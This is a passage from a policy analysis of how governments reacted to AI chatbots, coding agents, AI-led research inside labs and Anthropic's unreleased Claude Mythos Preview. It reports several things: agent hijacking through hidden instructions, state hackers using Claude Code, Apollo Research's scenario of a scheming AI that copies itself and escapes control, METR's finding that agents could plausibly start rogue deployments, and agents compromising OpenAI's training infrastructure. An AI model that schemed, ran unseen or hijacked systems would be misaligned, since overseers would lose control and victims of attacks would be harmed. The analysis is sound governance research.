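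The Take It Down Act suggests that identifiable victims can matter more than a famous product. So does California's legislative analysis, which relies on the stories of two teenagers and includes no estimate of how many others chatbots had harmed. Politicians may also see themselves as possible victims. Lena Schilling, an Austrian member of the European Parliament who criticized the slow enforcement of the EU ban, had been a target of deepfakes.

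Ease of drafting is a weaker explanation for why legislators took up these subjects, though it helps explain which bills became law. California's governor signed SB 243 after legislators removed its audit requirements and its rules on addictive features. He vetoed a broader bill, the LEAD for Kids Act, which would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that could foreseeably harm them in certain ways. A requirement to display a crisis line is much simpler to write and to obey than one to prove that a chatbot will not foreseeably cause harm.

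But states also passed laws on frontier models, which are complex and had no comparable victims. California and Illinois did not need a popular product or an injured child to legislate. California enacted its frontier law, SB 53, two weeks before its companion-chatbot law, SB 243. In Illinois, a frontier law passed in the same session that a companion-chatbot bill failed, according to Steptoe.

President Trump's executive order of December 2025 spared child-safety laws from federal challenge, which may partly explain the growth in companion-chatbot laws in 2026. It cannot explain the EU ban or the laws that California and New York had already passed. The order also exempted rules on data centers, yet states passed 28 data-center laws by July 2026, compared with 27 by the same date in 2025. The number of companion-chatbot laws grew far more, so an exemption alone seems insufficient to explain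 that growth, although data-center laws did shift from tax breaks towards restrictions. The child-safety exemption may itself have reflected public concern about children.

### The case for following products

There is a good case for paying attention to products, although doing so is often presented as a failure to see the real frontier. These harms depended on how people used the systems. To humiliate someone with an image model, a user has to give it a photograph and share the result. Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America, quoted by Michigan Public, called Grok "a further and significant escalation" because X combined the editing tool with an easy way to distribute the images. Testing the model alone would have missed the part of the problem that came from distribution.

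Products in public use also give legislators evidence of harm. Parents found their children's conversations with Character.AI, and outsiders could count Grok's images because they were public posts. Legislators who want to regulate an unreleased model usually have to rely on the company's account or on predictions, and they risk writing rules for the wrong dangers.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make a more general argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how people and organizations change. If they are right, a new capability will often take time to spread, and governments can learn from its early uses. This gives governments a reason to watch adoption at least as closely as test scores, although it is not a defense of chatbot laws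 in particular. They also call for stronger institutions and greater resilience across society.

Rules for products can also influence development. The EU ban allows companies to keep developing the technical ability to generate images, but the safeguards it mentions include cleaning the training data and training a model to refuse requests, both of which a developer has to do before release. Brennen notes that one California proposal would go further and require companies to assess a companion chatbot's risks before offering it to the public.

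This approach usually requires someone to be hurt first, even though useful evidence may exist earlier. The California committee's analysis quotes OpenAI's August 2024 report on its model GPT-4o. During early testing, the company had seen people use language that suggested an emotional bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together." OpenAI thought these cases seemed harmless but deserved further study. Its staff could observe such behavior before the public could, and outsiders learned of it only because the company chose to report it.

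Acharya and Delaney warn that internal models can also cause harm before they are released. The argument from slow adoption is much weaker in those cases, because the developer is the first user and can use the model without customers, an app store or a sales campaign. Waiting for public complaints would not help, since the people best placed to complain would be the company's own employees.

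## Coding agents sold to professionals

Grok and the companion chatbots had both millions of ordinary users and identifiable victims, so they cannot show whether a product needs a mass audience to attract governance attention. Coding agents are a better test because most of their users write software for a living, although anyone can subscribe.

### What an agent does

Suppose an online shop charges customers twice for delivery whenever they enter a discount code. A programmer who describes the fault to a chatbot gets an explanation and perhaps some corrected code, but still has to find the right file, paste in the code and check that it works. A coding agent can search the shop's files for the code that calculates delivery charges, place a test order to reproduce the fault, edit the code and run the shop's automated tests. If a test fails because the edit broke the refund page, the agent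 tries a different edit. The programmer may see only the finished change and a request to approve it.

A coding agent is a language model running in a loop. The model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose the next one. Programmers can usually make the agent ask permission before risky steps, such as running a command.

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* that an agent can cause harm directly, while a chatbot often causes harm only when a person acts on what it wrote. An agent with access to a shop's database could delete the customer records, and a criminal could use the same kind of agent to attack somebody else's network.

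### Release and use

Anthropic released Claude Code as a preview in February 2025 and to all customers in May. OpenAI released Codex in April as a program that runs on the user's own computer, and in May as a service that runs on OpenAI's servers. Cursor, a code editor on sale since 2023, made its agent the default way of working in early 2025.

By mid-2026 coding agents were in common use among programmers. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 90% of the more than 15,000 professional developers it surveyed worldwide between May and July used them at work at least weekly, and 68% used them daily. Claude Code was the most widely used, by 39% of developers, up from 18% in January. Codex had grown from 3% to 16%, while Cursor had fallen from 18% to 12%. JetBrains sells programming tools, including agents, and its surveys may overrepresent its own customers, although it adjusts the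 results for this.

Coding agents have a large audience for a professional tool, but a small one compared with the 100 million monthly users that ChatGPT gained in its first two months. Codex had about 20 million weekly users in August 2026, according to *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu. That figure may include people who used only ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for office tasks, because OpenAI had counted the two products together in July.

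Coding agents bring in more revenue than the size of their audience suggests. Huxiu puts Claude Code's annualized revenue at about $2.5 billion in February 2026 and more than $14 billion in June. Yet JetBrains found that only 27% of professional developers had heard of Codex in January 2026, so probably few legislators had.

### The espionage disclosure

On November 13, 2025, Anthropic announced that hackers had used Claude Code to spy on companies and governments. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign with "high confidence" to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. People chose the targets and made the main decisions, but Claude Code did 80–90% of the work, with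 some mistakes, such as inventing passwords.

Members of Congress responded quickly. Andrew Garbarino, chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, discussed the report on television the following week. On November 26, thirteen days after the disclosure, he and two subcommittee chairmen asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify. They argued in their letter (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2025) that the incident showed what a state-backed group could now do with "commercially available U.S. AI systems", even when the provider had strong safeguards.

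The House Committee on Homeland Security's press release, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), imprecisely describes the incident as an attack "against the U.S. company", as if Anthropic had been the target. Anthropic's witness, Logan Graham, who leads its team that tests models for dangerous abilities, later told the committee that nobody had hacked the company itself.

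On December 2, Senators Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, and Joni Ernst, a Republican, wrote to the National Cyber Director, who coordinates federal cybersecurity policy. Hassan and Ernst (2025) asked six questions, including which agencies were investigating and whether the hackers had targeted the US government, and requested answers by January 9.

The House hearing on December 17 covered quantum computing and cloud services as well as Claude Code. Andy Ogles, one of the subcommittee chairmen, discussed quantum computing, AI and cloud services in his opening statement but never mentioned Claude Code, according to the official record, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). During the questioning, however, members concentrated on Anthropic's report, according to LaCasse's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum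 computing*. Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, asked what would happen if AI replaced the people who had helped to detect the attack. Graham asked Congress for faster testing of models' national-security capabilities, a channel for developers to report threats to agencies, and better AI for defenders.

LaCasse reports that nobody at the hearing made a concrete legislative proposal, although Ogles suggested a bipartisan working group. The most specific request from a member was to extend an expiring 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks.

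The committee kept following the subject. In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic briefed its staff on newer models with stronger hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026).

### What the response shows about audience and release

| Event | Claude Code |
|---|---|
| The capability existed | By February 2025 |
| Outsiders could learn of it | February 2025 |
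| The public could use it | February 2025 as a preview; May 2025 for all customers |
| The harm became widely known | November 13, 2025 |
| Government first acted | November 26, 2025, with the House letters; perhaps September in private |

Congress responded to coding agents almost as fast as it had to chatbots, so a prompt response did not require a mass audience. After the Raine lawsuit, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took 16 days to act and the Senate took about three weeks to hold a hearing. With Anthropic, the House letters came after 13 days and the hearing after nearly five weeks.

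Release was not enough either, because Claude Code had been on general sale for just over six months before the House committee wrote its letters. Evidence of harm prompted the letters, although the harm was much less visible than a teenager's death. Anthropic described the kinds of organization the hackers had targeted but named none, and outsiders learned of the campaign because the company chose to publish a report. The episode therefore fits the disclosure explanation about as well as the harm explanation. China's involvement also gave a homeland security committee an obvious reason to act.

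Some officials probably knew about the campaign two months before the public did, since Anthropic says it worked with authorities during the ten days after it detected the campaign in mid-September. Hassan and Ernst's first question was when the company had told the National Cyber Director or one of the agencies that the office works with. If those agencies acted in September, specialists inside government responded before Congress and the press did.

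The responses differed more in outcome than in speed. The FTC's orders were legally binding, and California enacted its companion-chatbot law less than two months after the Raine lawsuit. The espionage disclosure led to letters and a hearing.

### Standards and guidance for agents

Government specialists had studied agents before Claude Code went on sale. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute published tests of "agent hijacking", in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an agent will read. The institute later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

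In February 2026 CAISI began a program on agents in general. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* sets out plans to support industry-led standards, help develop open-source protocols and fund or conduct research on agents' security and identity. (Identity here means how a website can tell which agent it is dealing with and whom the agent represents.) NIST asked for evidence on security by March 9 and for comments on identity by April 2. NIST says it worries that people and businesses will be slow to adopt agents they cannot trust. The initiative is thus partly a safety program and partly a way to promote an American industry, and it imposes no duties on developers.

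On May 1 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency, and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain published advice on adopting agents. CISA (2026) notes that organizations are increasingly using agents in critical work. Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) calls the 30-page document the first cybersecurity guidance on agents from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of these five countries. This guidance too is voluntary, and it is aimed at organizations that use agents.

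The European Union explained how its existing law applied to agents. In April 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that the AI Act covered agents "mainly" as general-purpose AI systems (Bertuzzi 2026, *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems*). Her comments led to doubts about whether every agent counts as an AI system under the Act, a question that Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, had raised (MLex, *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*). By May 12 the Commission had updated its official answers to say that the Act does cover agents, according to a note from the law firm ECIJA (2026, *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA*).

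This is a reasonable amount of official activity for a technology that had been widely available for about a year, but it looks small beside the 14 state laws on companion chatbots from the first half of 2026. The two totals are not strictly comparable, because a legislature can regulate agents without naming them. California's AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, stops companies from using the defense that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. The law covers every kind of AI but may matter most for agents. Even so, nearly all the work specifically on agents was advice from specialist agencies, while legislators passed binding rules for chatbots.

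### What developers disclose

*The AI Agent Index* is a public database of agents and their safety features. Its first edition (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) found that developers shared plenty of information about what their agents could do but little about how they managed risks.

The second edition covers 30 widely used agents available at the end of 2025. Staufer and colleagues searched public documents for 45 pieces of information about each agent, eight of them about safety. They found nothing for 135 of the 240 safety entries (56%). The developers of 25 agents disclosed no results from their own safety tests, and only three agents had documented outside testing. Nine agents had published capability scores, often without matching safety results.

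Four agents had a system card (a developer's report on a system's abilities and risks) for the agent itself, not just for its underlying model. These included Codex and Claude Code, which was the only agent with some information in all eight safety categories. The leading coding agents are therefore better documented than most of the market. Agents that businesses use to automate work such as sales and support had the largest gaps, with two thirds of their safety entries empty.

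The index measures what companies publish, so an empty entry could mean that a company ran tests and kept the results private. The researchers gave developers four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 provided substantive comments. The index also leaves out agents that can only write code, such as GitHub Copilot, and agents that companies use only internally. Agents that help AI companies with their own research can therefore go without even this voluntary scrutiny.

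### Whether existing law already covers agents

The lack of laws written for agents would not matter much if other laws did the same job, as the European Commission argues they do in the EU. Its *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says that agents are not a separate legal category but that the Act's definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models are "sufficient to cover AI agents". The Act's bans on harmful manipulation and its transparency rules apply to agents. An agent that screened job applicants would also face the high-risk rules from December 2027.

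These rules for AI systems impose few requirements on a coding agent. A programmer who opens Claude Code already knows that it is AI, and repairing an online shop is unlikely to count as high-risk. The main protection comes from the duties of the underlying model's provider. The Commission can consider a model's autonomy and tool use when deciding whether it poses systemic risk. If it does, the provider must assess the risks of using the model in agents.

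That covers Anthropic and OpenAI fairly well, since they build both the model and the agent, but it works less well for the many companies that build agents on another company's model. Staufer and colleagues argue that important risks come from an agent's planning, memory and tools, which a test of the model alone can miss. The Commission calls its views on agents "only preliminary" and has sought outside help with evaluating the safety of agents.

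Legal experts also question how far the Act reaches. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes Gianmarco Gori of Vrije Universiteit Brussel, who describes the Act as "product legislation" built around placing things on the market. That focus is a serious problem for models that cause harm during testing, but less of one for Claude Code, which is a product. Enforcement may be the greater difficulty for agents on sale. Brando Benifei, one of the Act's lead negotiators, told Soares that the EU's AI Office has enough powers but needs more political support, money and expertise to use them.

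Computer-crime law covers the espionage case, because breaking into a company's network is illegal whether a person or an agent does it. But prosecutors are unlikely to reach hackers who work for a foreign government. The law is easier to enforce against companies that operate openly. Amazon threatened legal action against Perplexity, an AI search company, because Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, did not identify itself as an agent. Amazon sued under computer-fraud law in November 2025.

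Contracts give professional buyers more protection than a teenager has with a chatbot. A bank can have its lawyers and security staff examine an agent before buying it, and can refuse to buy. Suppliers have responded, and 25 of the 30 agents in the index came with some recognized compliance standard. But many of these standards cover data security and do not test how an agent behaves. Contracts also let Anthropic ban the hackers' accounts without waiting for a court. But the hackers could attack organizations that were not Anthropic's customers, and a contract protects outsiders only if the company detects the misuse and decides to act.

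The argument from existing law is therefore stronger in Europe than in the United States. Europe has binding rules for the models behind most agents, so its lack of a separate agent law is weak evidence of neglect. US federal law has no equivalent, and the reporting channel that Graham requested in December 2025 would have filled a gap left by computer-crime law and contracts.

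## AI used for research inside the companies that build it

Claude Code and Codex were sold publicly, so outsiders could try them and report what went wrong. AI companies also use AI in their own research, sometimes with tools and models they don't sell. The public learns about this work mainly from the companies themselves, sometimes long after it began, so the dates of disclosure matter even more than they do for products.

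### AlphaEvolve

Google announced AlphaEvolve on May 14, 2025, after using it for at least a year. AlphaEvolve is a coding agent that looks for better algorithms. An engineer gives it a working program and an automatic way to score the results. Google's Gemini models propose changes to the program, other software runs and scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round.

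One of AlphaEvolve's early tasks was to find a better rule for assigning computing jobs to machines in Google's data centers. A machine that has run out of memory can't take another job even if its processors are idle, so better matching gets more work out of the same equipment. Google said that AlphaEvolve's rule had been running for over a year and recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide. AlphaEvolve, which uses Gemini, had also made one calculation in Gemini's training 23% faster. This shortened the training by only 1%, but it meant that Gemini was already helping to build its successors.

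Google published some of AlphaEvolve's mathematical results with the announcement, and mathematicians could check those. They could not check the 0.7%.

### The olympiad model

On July 19, 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The company did not plan to release the model for months. The model solved five of the six problems within the contestants' time limits and without using the internet, scoring 35 out of 42 points. OpenAI ran the test outside the official competition and had three former medalists grade the proofs. Its researchers described the model as a general reasoning system rather than a specialized mathematics program.

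As far as outsiders can tell, this capability was secret for a much shorter time than AlphaEvolve. The contestants had attempted the problems only three days earlier, although the model may have existed for longer. OpenAI published the proofs but did not say what else the model could do.

Competitors soon matched OpenAI's result. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Google DeepMind reported a gold-medal score that the contest's graders had confirmed, and in August it gave paying subscribers a faster, weaker version of its model. In November DeepSeek published an open-weight mathematics model that reached gold-medal standard on the same problems. From then on, others could get the capability regardless of what OpenAI did with its own model.

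### How Anthropic and OpenAI measure AI-led research

The use of AI to help build AI is harder to date, because it spread gradually through the companies' daily work. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed in *When AI builds itself* that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company added to its software in May. But a person can design an experiment, let Claude write all the code for it, and decide what the results mean, so the share of code is weak evidence of who is doing the research.

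In September Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. The company used its own models to rate the work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents this share as one of three measures for the public to follow. The others are how well people oversee AI agents' actions and how the company divides its computing power.

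OpenAI measured how often agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. An AI classifier judged whether each task succeeded, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on September 6. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed and left out those with an uncertain outcome. By October, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users.

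The 46% success rate covers only the tasks that researchers chose to delegate to agents, not all of OpenAI's research. If a team had 100 research tasks and delegated 40 of them, agents would have finished about 18 of the 100 at that rate. The comparison with March may also understate how much agents improved, because OpenAI found that researchers delegated longer and more complex work as the year went on.

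In mid-August, OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every day of human work. This figure measures how long the agents ran, so an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds a full workday to the total. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) instead describes it as more than three days of research output. OpenAI also noted that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote, and that people still set research priorities.

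### Why the estimates are hard to check

In each case the company chose the measure, held the data and used an AI system as the judge. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology had warned in January, in *When AI Builds AI*, that evidence about automated AI research was "almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases". Companies have since published much more, but nearly all of it is still voluntary.

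A high estimate may impress investors, while a low one may keep a company below a safety threshold that it set for itself. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 concluded that the company's models posed very little risk of automating research. According to the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, that conclusion depended mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because the models had already reached the top of most of the company's tests. METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too broad to be good evidence, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

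METR, an independent research group, tried to measure how much AI speeds up programmers by having them do some tasks with it and some without. By early 2026, many developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who benefited most were probably the most likely to refuse, so METR (2026) treated its results as only very weak evidence of how much the speedup had grown.

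The best outside check so far took place at Anthropic. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff there, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. It took no payment, although Anthropic let it use Claude for free. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup. If both estimates are right, then without AI's help progress would still have been about 20% faster than in the earlier period.

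Both estimates are very uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the test scores, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Readers also cannot repeat the analysis, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic reasonably wanted to avoid helping competitors, but the public now has to trust METR's summary instead of Anthropic's.

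METR's access revealed a difference between the public and confidential versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. In the confidential version, it said the pace had plausibly already doubled. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the confidential report's leading indicators. The public statement was literally accurate, but saying the speedup was about twofold would have been more informative.

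Experts who accept a company's data can still disagree about what the data mean. Anthropic once estimated that its overall progress would double only if employees became roughly ten times more productive than they already were, which implies about 40 times their productivity without AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that progress would double if staff worked about five times as fast. Which estimate is right matters more than a few percentage points in any survey, because it determines whether today's agents are a convenience or the start of much faster AI development.

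Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities most useful for AI research are also becoming harder to measure, and this may continue as models improve. The companies have begun to share other data. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on December 4, Kaplan (2026) charts how well Anthropic's models predict text after the first stage of training. OpenAI had already published a similar chart. These charts can show how fast models are improving, but not how much of the improvement is AI's own work.

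### How an unreleased model could cause harm

In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that testing before sale does not suit powerful AI, which can endanger people who never use it. Most products are tested that way because their main danger is to the customer. METR wanted precautions for AI similar to those governments require of laboratories, which must secure dangerous pathogens long before anyone sells a vaccine.

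Internal models often have fewer safeguards than public ones. A chatbot for the public has training and filters that make it refuse to help with, say, a cyberattack. The company's own researchers may use a "helpful-only" version that complies with any request, because refusals get in the way of their work. The company can accept this because it knows who its employees are. But an employee with bad intentions could get help from the model that a customer would be refused.

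These models may also have much wider access than public chatbots. Kwon and Casper point out that an internal research system might be able to read the company's private code, change experimental software, start training runs and give instructions to other AI systems. When a public chatbot misunderstands a request, it usually gives a bad answer, but an agent that misunderstands one while preparing a training run could alter the next model, and people might not notice until much later.

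If AI agents are good at research, the next model arrives sooner and is better at research. With each new model, people have more work to review and less time to find mistakes.

A model can be stolen even if the company never uses it. Withdrawing a product or telling staff to stop using a system leaves the weights on the company's computers, where a spy or criminal could copy them. METR therefore wanted companies to improve their security before training more powerful models, and to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use. It acknowledged that keeping a model's existence secret gives some protection against thieves, so more openness could increase the risk of theft.

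### Apollo Research's two scenarios

The safety organization Apollo Research described two ways these risks could lead to catastrophe. In the first, a company unknowingly delegates its research to a "scheming" AI, one that secretly pursues its own goals while appearing to behave normally. The AI uses its access to influence how the company trains its successors and to make hidden copies of itself. Stix and colleagues warn that by the time anyone notices, people may be unable to regain control.

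In the second scenario, the AI may do exactly what its owners want. AI research inside one company speeds up so much that its private systems become far more capable than anything available to outsiders. The company then gains economic and political power that no public body can see or check. In the extreme case, a small group uses the systems to overthrow a government.

Both scenarios depended heavily on forecasts when Apollo published them in April 2025. Stix and colleagues cited company leaders who expected AI to match or surpass people by about 2030. They also quoted Dario Amodei's March 2025 prediction that AI might be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* found that this had not happened after seven months, even at Anthropic. But the prediction seems to have been wrong more about timing than direction,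 since Claude was writing over 80% of Anthropic's new code by May 2026.

The 2025 forecast that AI would take over a substantial part of AI research is now roughly true. There is also some evidence for the early steps of the loss-of-control scenario. METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in the first half of 2026. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents at these companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run without people's knowledge. On July 20 OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

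The later steps are still predictions. A small rogue deployment is much less serious than one that people cannot stop, and OpenAI found the problem and shut down the service. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's threshold for an early warning.

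The power scenario depends even more on forecasts, because it requires one company to get far ahead and stay there unnoticed. The olympiad result is modest evidence against this, since a competitor matched it within two days and an open-weight model within about four months. Competitors may not catch up as quickly if AI starts to speed up research much more at one company than at others. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, estimates from METR's findings that AI could be improving itself without human help in less than a year, but calls this a "naive extrapolation".

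### Which disclosures led to government action

| Event | AlphaEvolve | OpenAI's olympiad model | AI-led research at Anthropic and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capability existed | By May 2024 | By July 2025 | Gradually, with rapid growth between February and October 2026 |
| Outsiders could learn of it | May 14, 2025 | July 19, 2025 | June to November 2026, from the companies' figures |
| The public could use it | December 2025, for selected Google Cloud customers | No clear date; a comparable open-weight model in November 2025 | Similar coding agents from February 2025; not the internal systems |
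| Government first acted | No known action | No known action | By September 29, 2025, with a California law and a US Senate bill |

No hearing, inquiry or bill appears to have resulted from the announcement of AlphaEvolve or of the olympiad result. Governments can't be faulted for not responding to AlphaEvolve in its first year, when only Google and perhaps a few people it had briefed knew about it, but they could have responded after May 2025. OpenAI announced its olympiad result almost immediately, and that also seems to have prompted no action. The consumer-product explanation predicts this lack of response, and so does the harm explanation, because neither system had hurt anyone. The disclosure explanation fits poorly because it predicts that governments will respond once a capability is public.

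On AI-led research, by contrast, government work began well before Anthropic and OpenAI published their estimates. In November 2024, the American and British AI safety institutes published joint tests of a Claude model that included its ability to help develop AI. In September 2025, a year before the companies' estimates, California enacted SB 53, which covers some risks from internal use. On the same day, U.S. senators introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would have the government test for scheming and loss of control. Kwon and Casper find, however, that the act could be enforced only against released systems.

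Legislators may have been reacting to companies' earlier public statements about automating their research, since the 26% and 46% figures did not exist yet. Google, for example, said in 2024 that AI was generating more than a quarter of its new code. Warnings from groups such as METR and Apollo probably mattered more, because the bills address the dangers those groups described rather than the productivity gains companies advertised. This makes AI-led research one of the better examples of experts setting the agenda.

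The effect of the 2026 figures is harder to identify. Several security incidents had alarmed officials over the summer. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a slowdown and mandatory safety rules around the time of the company's September post, and Amodei also argued for slowing down that month. Any later government action could have been a response to these incidents or appeals as much as to the figures.

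Engadget covered Anthropic's estimate on the day it came out (Campbell (2026), *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), and so did KSL, a local broadcaster in Utah. A San Diego television station carried the Associated Press report on METR's findings (Scripps News (2026), *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). These articles show that general news outlets sometimes cover AI that their readers cannot use, but they are too few to show how much attention the subject received compared with chatbots.

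### What a regulator could do with a mathematics result

Officials could reasonably say that the olympiad result gave them nothing to regulate. The five correct proofs harmed nobody and broke no law, and the model had no customers to protect. Even a legislator who took the announcement very seriously would have struggled to say what OpenAI should stop doing. AlphaEvolve's data-center work was an even less likely target for regulation, since companies constantly try to use their computers more efficiently.

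This is a good argument against a law about mathematics, and it makes the lack of government action weaker evidence that officials care only about products. It is a less convincing reason not to ask questions. If the model really was a general reasoning system, the same advance might have made it better at finding flaws in software. A committee could have asked OpenAI whether its staff were already using the model, which dangerous abilities the company had tested for and how it was protecting the weights. Congress questioned Anthropic about Claude Code without a new law, although in that case it had an attack to ask about.

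AI-led research gives regulators more to examine, such as the agents' permissions, the records of what they did and the computing power they used. Kwon and Casper compare it with nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site, and with drug trials, which companies must describe to regulators before starting them. Rules for AI research would be harder to write, partly because Anthropic and OpenAI measure different things when they report how much research their systems do.

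A rule that covers only one model might also achieve less than it seems to. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its new Astra model because of its possible hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power used for Astra's reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, fell by 59%. Researchers moved much of their work to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. The restriction may well have made Astra safer to work on, but it hardly reduced the total amount of this kind of training. OpenAI argues that the law should require it and other companies to report publicly on their progress toward AI that improves itself.

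## Claude Mythos Preview: an unreleased model that governments noticed

AlphaEvolve and OpenAI's olympiad model seem to have led to no government action, as the consumer-product explanation predicts. Claude Mythos Preview is the strongest case against that explanation. When Anthropic announced it on April 7, 2026, the company said it did not plan to make the model generally available. That same day, the US Treasury secretary and the Federal Reserve chair warned the heads of some of the largest American banks about the model.

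### Six weeks inside Anthropic

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that during training, the company saw signs that the model would be very capable and worried that it might damage internal systems. Anthropic therefore spent 24 hours reviewing the model's behavior before letting staff use it widely, which it had not done with any earlier model. Internal use began on February 24, six weeks before the announcement.

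Outsiders first learned of the model on March 26, when Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files publicly searchable. One was a draft announcement that called the model "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Anthropic blamed human error and confirmed that a few customers were already testing the model. Three days later, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the company was privately warning top government officials that the model made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year.

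The April announcement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), set out a plan to restrict access to the model. Eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, could use it to find and fix flaws in important software, as could more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain such software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. On June 2 it announced an expansion to about 200 organizations, with partners in more than 15 countries, according to 9to5Mac (2026). NATO was reportedly one of the partners.

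Anthropic said it withheld the model mainly because of its hacking ability, and that its own safety policy did not require it to do so. Cost may have been another reason, since the leaked draft described the model as expensive to run. Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos* compares the decision with OpenAI's choice to hold back GPT-2, an early language model, in 2019. OpenAI had only a general worry about how people might misuse machine-written text, while Anthropic could point to specific flaws in widely used software.

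### How well the model could hack

A "zero-day" is a flaw that a program's developers don't know about, so they have no fix ready when an attacker first uses it. Anthropic's researchers reported that Mythos Preview had found zero-days in every major operating system and web browser, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. To use a flaw, an attacker needs an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of it. Anthropic's previous best model had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with Mythos Preview in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, and it produced 181 working exploits.

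Anthropic had not trained the model specifically to do this. Carlini and colleagues attribute the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Any company that builds a better programming model may therefore also build a better hacking model without intending to.

Anthropic benefits when customers think its models are powerful, so outside tests are better evidence than its own. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports tests by the British government's AI Security Institute. In one set of exercises, a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time at the expert level, where no model had completed a task before April 2025. The institute also simulated a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in three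 of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

The simulated network was an easier target than many real ones because it had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

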